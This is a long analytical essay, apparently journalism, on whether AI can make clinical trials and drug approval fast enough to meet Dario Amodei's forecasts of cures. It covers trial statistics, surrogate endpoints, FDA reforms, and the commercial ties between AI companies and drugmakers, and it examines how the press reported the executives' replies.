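Cancer medicine has a precedent for fast human trials. Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, blocks the abnormal protein that drives the disease. In its first trial, it restored normal blood counts in nearly all the patients who took an adequate dose. That trial began in June 1998, and the FDA approved the drug in May 2001. Just under three years is very fast, but it is still almost three times Amodei's one year, and few diseases have a single cause that a pill can block.

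### Why the waiting may not shrink

A smaller trial shortens recruitment but not necessarily treatment. If doctors can recruit 50 patients a month and have to treat each for 18 months, cutting 50 patients from the trial saves a month of recruitment, but the last patient recruited still needs 18 months of treatment.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Patients in both groups | Months to recruit | Months in total |
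|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,052 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 264 | 5 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 66 | 1 | 19 |

Doubling the effect saves 16 months. Doubling it again saves only four, because nearly all the remaining time is treatment.

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, replies to Amodei in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Teslo mainly argues that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. The reply quotes him as predicting one-year trials on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In the transcript, the host supposes that a trial takes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". He does give the one-year figure in his essay, though, so the criticism still applies to him.

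Whether a stronger drug also shortens the treatment period depends on the disease. Placebo patients in the lecanemab trial declined by 1.66 points in 18 months. If the decline was steady, they lost about 0.55 points in the first six months. A drug that stopped Alzheimer's completely would therefore beat the placebo by about 0.55 points after six months, slightly more than lecanemab did after 18. Researchers could probably test such a drug in a third of the time without needing more patients, which supports Amodei's argument.

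Prevention takes much longer to test because people who don't yet have symptoms hardly decline at all. For years, even a perfect preventive drug would look much like a placebo. This matters because Amodei, in his essay, puts most of his hope for Alzheimer's in prevention.

Heart disease also develops over decades, so doctors can wait a long time to learn how well even a good drug works. In a trial of evolocumab, which lowers LDL (the "bad" cholesterol), researchers assigned 12,257 people who had never had a heart attack or stroke to the drug or a placebo. The drug cut major cardiovascular events by 25% over more than four years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025). The College's *New Research Shows Benefits of Evolocumab, Laroprovstat* (2026) reports that the drug halved heart attacks over a median of 4.6 years among 3,627 participants who had already had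 a narrowed artery opened. An effect that large might have been visible sooner, but the researchers had to plan for a smaller one because companies rarely know before a trial how well their drug works.

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats without ovaries, and the results predict unusually well how the drugs will work in people. About 84% of osteoporosis drugs that reach Phase 3 pass it, compared with 58% of all drugs. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage trials, which suggests that companies need more than reliable candidates. Fractures are infrequent, so a Phase 3 trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

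A drug that prevented nearly all fractures could be tested in far fewer people if the trial compared it with a placebo, and Amodei could make this point in reply. But osteoporosis already has effective drugs, and doctors can't ethically leave high-risk patients untreated for years. The new drug has to beat an existing one, so the difference the trial must detect, δ, is smaller than the new drug's full effect.

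Slow trials also influence which diseases companies work on. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts quick measures of benefit, attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI produces many more candidate drugs, companies will probably test the ones with quick trials first, which could further delay treatments for diseases that need slow trials.

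Trials must also be large and long enough to reveal safety problems. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial with 526 people on the drug has about a 41% chance of including at least one case, and a trial with 132 has about a 12% chance. For drugs that people will take for years, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including at least 100 for a full year. A regulator might accept less safety data for a drug that treats a fatal disease, but not for a pill that millions of healthy people would take to prevent one.

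### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers can avoid much of the wait by measuring a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Enlicitide is a pill that acts on the same target as evolocumab. In its Phase 3 trial of 2,909 participants, LDL cholesterol fell by 57% in 24 weeks on the drug and rose by 3% on the placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CORALreef Lipids* (2026). The evolocumab trial had more than four times as many participants and took more than four years.

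Doctors trust LDL as a surrogate because many earlier trials of several kinds of drug found that lowering it prevents heart attacks. Lp(a) also looked like a good surrogate, because the genetic evidence against it was "as strong as observational science gets", according to epocrates.

In November 2026 researchers presented the full results for pelacarsen. The drug lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%, but it did not delay heart attacks, strokes and other events compared with a placebo, the American Heart Association reports. If regulators had accepted Lp(a) as a surrogate, Novartis might have won approval years earlier based on much smaller trials, and patients would now be injecting themselves every month with a drug that does not appear to help them.

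The reasons for the failure are still unclear. Before the full results came out, Gogan, Ardelean and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Lipoprotein(a) After Myocardial Infarction* that treatment may have started too late in the disease, or that the drug may not have lowered Lp(a) by enough in absolute terms. The length of treatment may also matter. According to epocrates, earlier modelling suggested that a large reduction might cut events by 20% if it lasted five years. If the benefit builds up that slowly, a shorter trial would miss it. Amgen and Eli Lilly are testing other Lp(a) drugs, Lilly's partly in people who have not yet had a cardiovascular event, and they expect results in 2028 and 2029. A company that wanted to learn from all three trials before designing the next drug would have to wait until about 2029.

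Relying on a bad surrogate can also kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that these beats led to sudden death. In a later large trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on the placebo.

AI could help to find better surrogates by searching old trials for early changes that predict later outcomes. Teslo thinks this would be useful but points out that researchers spent 12 years trying to establish bone density as a surrogate for fractures. The data were scattered among many companies, and nobody had much reason to pay for a measure that all their competitors could then use. These were bigger obstacles than the science. Better software also can't establish a surrogate for a disease that has no effective drug, because researchers need at least one drug that changes both the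 marker and the outcome to be sure that changing the marker changes the outcome.

### What made the COVID-19 vaccine trials fast

Amodei's main example of a quick trial is the two mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months. That is the time from the first volunteer's injection in March 2020 to emergency authorisation in December. Neither vaccine had full FDA approval before August 2021.

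The vaccine effort was still a remarkable achievement, and much of its method would work elsewhere. Companies overlapped the phases of testing instead of finishing one before planning the next. Governments paid for doses in advance, so factories could start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed the data as it came in.

But the researchers could also measure the outcome unusually quickly because the virus was spreading so fast. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,500 people, and within a few months 170 of them fell ill with COVID-19, including 162 who had received the placebo and 8 who had received the vaccine. More money or goodwill would not have made that many people develop Alzheimer's disease in the same period.

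Amodei writes that regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months. By his count that would have been May 2020, when researchers had results from only a small number of volunteers and no evidence that either vaccine prevented illness. The vaccines did work, so faster approval could have saved a great many lives, but regulators would have had to gamble on them without the large trial. Even that trial was too small to reveal a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, which doctors noticed in 2021 after millions of people had been vaccinated.

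### Simulated control groups

Half the patients in a typical trial get the placebo or the standard treatment. Some researchers want to replace part of that group with predictions. A model trained on past trials estimates how each participant would have done without the drug, and the researchers compare the estimate with that participant's actual result.

The cautious version keeps a real control group and uses the predictions to remove some of the random variation between patients. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual results, the trial needs about (1 − r²) times as many patients as it would without the predictions. With a correlation of 0.5, the trial in the earlier example would need about 395 patients per group instead of 526. The European regulator accepted a method of this kind in 2022. The risk is small because a poor model reduces the number of patients needed by less,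 but does not make a useless drug look good.

The bolder version has no real control group, which halves the number of patients and means that none of them get a placebo. Any error in the model then leads directly to an error in the estimate of the drug's effect. In the pelacarsen trial, for example, patients apparently had fewer heart attacks and strokes than the planners expected. If Novartis had given everyone the drug and compared the results with those expectations, pelacarsen could easily have seemed to work.

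Neither version shortens the wait, since researchers still have to follow the patients on the drug for just as long.

### Changes at the FDA

The FDA has been trying to speed up drug development. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs, which could save time before human trials. In June 2025 it created a voucher for drugs that serve national priorities, with the aim of reviewing them in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. The faster review could save a company most of a year after its trials end, but it would not shorten the trials.

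Other changes affect the trials themselves. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, methods that let researchers combine a new trial with evidence from earlier ones and so recruit fewer patients. In February two senior officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would by default ask for one main trial, backed by other evidence, instead of the traditional two. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so this saves more money than time. It also raises the risk of approving a useless drug, which the other evidence has to offset. At the usual significance level, such a drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two.

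The most radical change is for very rare genetic diseases. In 2025 doctors treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed in about six months for his particular mutation. Makary and Prasad then proposed a route to approve such therapies based on a plausible biological mechanism and good results in a handful of patients, instead of a large randomised trial. This route could matter for Amodei's forecast if "most diseases" means most by number, but it would not help with heart disease or depression.

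Teslo would go further and copy Australia, where an ethics committee can clear most early trials without the regulator's prior permission. People in the industry told Teslo informally that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. More early trials would also provide the human data that AI models most lack.

Amodei wants reform too. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval system could handle them and that "the pipeline will get jammed up". Haque's doubts about faster approvals also rest on bottlenecks in human trials and at regulators, according to Ya Libnan. Amodei is more hopeful than Haque that these bottlenecks will be removed.

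Narasimhan also thinks regulators might ask for less testing if researchers could convince them that they can predict how a drug will behave in people, Zhao reports. That would take a long record of correct predictions. If 59 drugs in a row that a model rated as near-certain to work succeeded in trials, a regulator could be about 95% confident that such predictions are right at least 95% of the time. Companies would have to run those 59 trials at the usual speed before anyone could safely shorten later ones.

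## Commercial interests and press coverage

Several articles presented the dispute as the technology industry against the drug industry. This fairly describes who made the predictions and who publicly rejected them in November 2026. But the two industries also work together on research, one drug company's chief executive sits on Anthropic's board, and some of the bluntest critics work in neither industry.

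### What each side stands to gain

Amodei made his boldest prediction in a video promoting Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic released the video on 10 November, and the offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Ya Libnan's reprint of the Reuters report. If investors attributed only 1% of that value to future medicines, that portion would be $15 billion.

Constantin quotes a smaller, more easily checked claim from the founders' letter to investors, that Anthropic's work can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". This may well be true of the writing. But in the case described on the podcast Cheeky Pint, a person then needed a few days to check what Claude had written, so "from months to days" would be closer.

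Isomorphic Labs was also raising money. It had raised $600 million in March 2025, the year Hassabis said AI might conquer all diseases in as little as ten years. It raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November, a week after Anthropic's video (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). The three rounds total $7.7 billion. An investor who thinks Hassabis might be right will pay more for a share of his drug company.

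Drugmakers have commercial reasons both to promote AI and to play down what it can do alone. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* describes their decades of proprietary research data as an advantage over technology companies. That data and the drugmakers' experience of running trials would both lose much of their value if an AI agent could find good drugs without the data. But drugmakers also want investors to believe that AI is making their research cheaper. It suits them best if people see AI as a powerful tool for companies with plenty of data and experience, and not much use to anyone else. This is quite close to what Soriot and Leiden said.

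Amodei says four major diseases will be gone in less than ten years, and Ricks says that is not likely. Both have money at stake, but that does not show that either is wrong.

A commercial interest makes a speaker's word weaker evidence. A reader might start out giving a forecast a 10% chance of being right. If an independent expert would endorse it 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, the expert's endorsement should raise that chance to about 31%. If a salesman would endorse it 90% of the time either way, his endorsement should leave the chance at 10%. Lowering it further would be the mistake people make when they treat a sales pitch as proof that the product is bad.

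Amodei published his forecast in an essay in October 2024, two years before the share sale, so the sale does not explain why he believes it. But Anthropic was already raising money from private investors at that time, so the date only partly answers the concern about commercial interest. The sale might help to explain why the video left out the essay's conditions.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest are also worth looking for, such as Insilico's admission that AI-discovered drugs had failed Phase 2 about as often as others. But the best check is to test the argument without relying on the speaker. For example, the claim that heart attacks in a trial take years to accumulate is true whether or not the person making it runs a drug company.

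### Partnerships and a shared director

Narasimhan has interests on several sides. He runs Novartis and is a director of Anthropic, which has started to develop drugs of its own. Novartis also does research with Isomorphic, whose parent company also owns Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. Anthropic's shares had been trading for four days when he said that AI was unlikely to cure cancer in five to ten years.

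His doubts are hard to dismiss as a drug executive's criticism of a competitor, because he has a duty to that competitor's shareholders. He also didn't side entirely with the drug industry. 赵 reports that he described AI companies as having high hopes and the drug industry as rather sceptical, and thought AI's actual abilities would probably fall somewhere between the two.

Most of the other large companies in the dispute also have ties to AI companies. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in May 2026 to give Claude to more than 30,000 employees, and that OpenAI has made agreements with Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly, Moderna and Sanofi. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* lists Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie among the companies that already use Claude. Lichtenberg reports that Isomorphic's partnerships with Lilly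 and Novartis focus on mutated proteins in pancreatic, lung and colorectal cancers that have so far resisted treatment. Novartis expanded its partnership in 2025.

| Drug company | Ties to AI companies | Limits and frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Novartis | Chief executive on Anthropic's board; research with Isomorphic | Chief executive doubts the timetable for curing cancer |
| Eli Lilly | Research with Isomorphic; joint investment of up to $1 billion with Nvidia; agreement with OpenAI | Sees AI companies as both allies and competitors |
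| Bristol Myers Squibb | Claude for over 30,000 staff; research with Anthropic | Sees AI companies more as partners |
| Novo Nordisk | Uses Claude Science; agreement with OpenAI | Gives them no proprietary data for training models |
| Sanofi | Uses Claude; agreement with OpenAI | Gives them no proprietary data for training models |
| GSK | None among the agreements described here | Its chief scientific officer calls Anthropic "another competitor" |

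The total value of AI partnerships in the drug industry rose by 120% between 2024 and 2025, according to GlobalData figures cited by Pharmaceutical Technology. So drug companies were paying for AI on a large scale while their leaders played down what it could do. These positions are consistent, since a company can expect a tool to be worth its price without expecting it to end cancer.

Aliza Apple of Lilly told Reuters that Lilly at first saw companies like Anthropic as vendors, which is how they presented themselves, but increasingly sees them as collaborators. She said they had no drug programmes of their own a year earlier, and "a year from now, it's anyone's guess". Lilly has also moved towards the AI companies' business by sharing its own models through the programme she runs.

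### Who gets the data

Novo Nordisk's policy on data is consistent with its goal, quoted by Jensen, of becoming "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company". A Novo scientist can ask Claude to analyse an experiment without the results being used to train the next version. If Novo let Anthropic train on its results, the next version might be better at obesity drugs for every customer, including Lilly, Novo's main competitor in that market.

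Each company therefore has a good reason to keep its data private, even if pooling it would give all of them better models. This matters for the forecast as well as the companies' profits. Sanofi's Matt Truppo told Reuters that when there is no data to train a model on, "it breaks down very quickly". If the largest drug companies all withhold their records, AI companies will have to rely on public data, buy data from smaller companies or produce their own.

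Anthropic set up a biology laboratory in September 2026, and its work has moved beyond computer evaluations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). It has also been buying companies. BioSpace reports that it paid around $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a New York start-up with fewer than ten employees. Anthropic was presumably paying for the people and their methods, since such a small company cannot have run many experiments.

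Luca Giani of the venture capital firm Alumni Ventures told Reuters that Anthropic and its rivals are looking for more such acquisitions and that "they are out to get more data". Anthropic did not answer Reuters' questions about its acquisition plans or its relationship with drugmakers.

### The AI companies' own drugs

Anthropic or Isomorphic could best answer the drug executives by developing a successful medicine. So far neither has tested a drug of its own in people.

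Anthropic published an update on its work on 27 October, two weeks before the video. The company says it has started its own drug discovery work, including programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, diseases in which the muscles waste away. Ramesh reports that Anthropic acknowledged most of the work in the update is still preclinical. 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* also reports that most of it has not reached human trials.

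The muscular dystrophy work comes from Mithril Medicine, a one-man company that Anthropic bought. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate contracts, deliveries and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months, he took a treatment for one form of muscular dystrophy from an idea to tests in mice, with positive early results. That is remarkable for one person, though many treatments that work in mice fail in people. If the treatment continues to do well, Anthropic expects to be ready for a human trial in late 2028 at the earliest. If approval then took the median 8 years, it would come in late 2036, around Amodei's deadline for the four diseases, which do not include muscular dystrophy.

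Anthropic chose its target diseases partly because large companies neglect them. According to The Decoder, it is looking for treatments that traditional drug companies consider unprofitable. This should reduce direct competition with the drugmakers, at least for now, and could help many patients whose diseases they neglect.

Claude's work for Anthropic's six partners is mostly on designing molecules and on paperwork, where the drug executives already agree that AI is useful. 龙 gives these examples:

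- For Divergence Labs, which is working on food allergies, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, almost by itself. In early screening, 20 of them stripped the antibody that triggers allergic reactions from immune cells, and three of those did so better than the current standard drug.
- BigHat Biosciences tested around 1,010 variants of its molecules in about ten weeks. Claude helped to reanalyse the data and change the experiments halfway through, and the best variant stuck to its target more than ten times as tightly.
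- For Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and 7 that they had missed, and cut the reviewers' time from over 25 hours to under 3.

The Enveda test is the most informative of the three because it compares Claude with people on the same documents, but readers would also need to know how many false alarms Claude raised. BigHat's result has no such comparison, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement its scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic also selected these examples shortly before selling shares.

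Only one of the partnerships 龙 describes deals directly with choosing targets, which Leiden and Narasimhan consider the most important problem. The investment firm The Column Group is setting up a drug company called Pleiades, which has used Claude to assess how promising 45 target-disease pairings are. Nobody will know whether the assessments were good until someone tests drugs against those targets in patients.

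Isomorphic has raised far more money for drug development but has no drug in human trials either. In its latest funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports positive preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases, from its own programmes and its work with partners. Hassabis says the money will help in "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials", but the announcement gives no date for the first trial. His latest deadline was the end of 2026, only six weeks after the announcement, so Isomorphic will probably miss it.

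Isomorphic looks slow mainly compared with Hassabis's own predictions, but is not late by the standards of other AI drug companies. Those companies took a median of 6.5 years from founding to start their first trial. At that pace, Isomorphic, founded in 2021, would start its first trial in 2027 or 2028.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's broader criticism that the technology industry has never created a successful drug company, and that such a company also needs factories, regulatory staff and a sales force of several thousand. This is a serious obstacle for an AI company that wants to become a drug company like Pfizer, but a less serious one if it wants to cure diseases, because it could license its drugs to an established drug company, as small biotech companies have done for decades.

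### Critics outside the drug industry

Many people besides drug executives rejected Amodei's timetable, so the executives' commercial interests are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the objections. Topol called the timetable impossible, although The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes him as a self-declared "superfan" of Hassabis, who had endorsed Topol's book *Super Agers*. His disagreement therefore counts for more than it would from someone who disliked the technology leaders. The Information had interviewed him and cancer researchers in August, three months before the video.

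Lauterbach, who also called the timetable impossible, is a politician and doctor with no drug company to defend. He and Topol both went further than the evidence supports, because nobody knows what AI will be able to do in 2032. Their expertise is in medicine, so they are more reliable on how long trials take than on how quickly AI will improve.

Other critics questioned Amodei's honesty. Marcus compared his claims to those of Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops of blood. The scientist Angela Rasmussen made the same comparison, joking that "we can test for every disease on earth with a single drop of blood". Holmes misled investors about what her machines could already do, and a jury convicted her of defrauding them. Amodei was predicting what AI will do and said "I think", so the comparison is unfair on the evidence so far, even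 if he turns out to be badly wrong. Marcus also has something of a stake, because he writes a newsletter known for criticising the AI industry.

Not all the optimists work for AI companies. Greka, a Harvard physician, is very hopeful, and even Yancopoulos expected rapid progress if someone collected enough data. Opinions on how soon cures will come vary a good deal within each industry, so a person's employer is a poor predictor of their view.

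### How the press told the story

Several news stories relied on the same few remarks, and some put them in a misleading order. Of the replies, journalists most often quoted Leiden's "complete BS". 金融界 had published it by 10:33 a.m. on 5 November, and 东方财富网 carried his comments that afternoon. On 7 November a German financial site published *KI soll Krebs heilen* (2026) under a headline about the drug industry now pushing back. Anthropic released its video three days later.

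On 11 November Shrivastav opened an article with Amodei's sentence about "relics of the past", went on to Hassabis and Musk, and then wrote that Leiden had dismissed "these projections". The phrase could refer to the whole industry's predictions, including the older ones, but most readers would assume that Leiden was answering Amodei's sentence, which he could not have heard when he spoke. A day later, Ramesh also started with the video, but named the claim that Leiden had rejected, about curing 90% of diseases in seven years.

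Getting the order wrong changes what Leiden seems to have said. The claim he rejected has a shorter deadline than the video's prediction and covers far more diseases, so someone could call it nonsense and still think the video's prediction merely unlikely. The wrong order also makes the executives all appear to be reacting to Anthropic's sales pitch, which might suggest they wanted to spoil it. Soriot, Leiden and Yancopoulos had spoken before the pitch began. But Anthropic's plan to sell shares was public by late October, so the correct dates don't rule out that motive.

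The number of articles also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. 金融界, 东方财富网, Shrivastav and Ramesh all describe Vertex's test of 50 AI companies, but they appear to depend on one man's account in a single Wall Street Journal interview.

Readers of November's headlines might have thought that the drug industry had changed its mind within weeks. In the first week, the headlines were about executives rejecting the idea that AI would cure disease. On 20 November, Ya Libnan ran a reprint under the headline "AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says". A week later, Waight (2026), in *Cash in as drug companies get an AI boost*, told investors that drug companies might see big breakthroughs and asked which of them would benefit.

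AstraZeneca, Lilly and Novartis appear in both kinds of story, though the industry's views had not changed. Their leaders doubted that AI would cure most diseases by 2036, while their scientists said it was helping them find drug candidates faster. The Reuters report contained both messages. It quoted Apple's remark that AI companies should cure one disease before talking about the rest, and an editor could have used that quotation to give the article the opposite headline.

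Similarly, MIT Technology Review headlined its December article as an explanation of how AI is "hijacking the drug industry from the inside", but Pfizer's Chris Boshoff, whom the magazine interviewed for it, described only gradual change.
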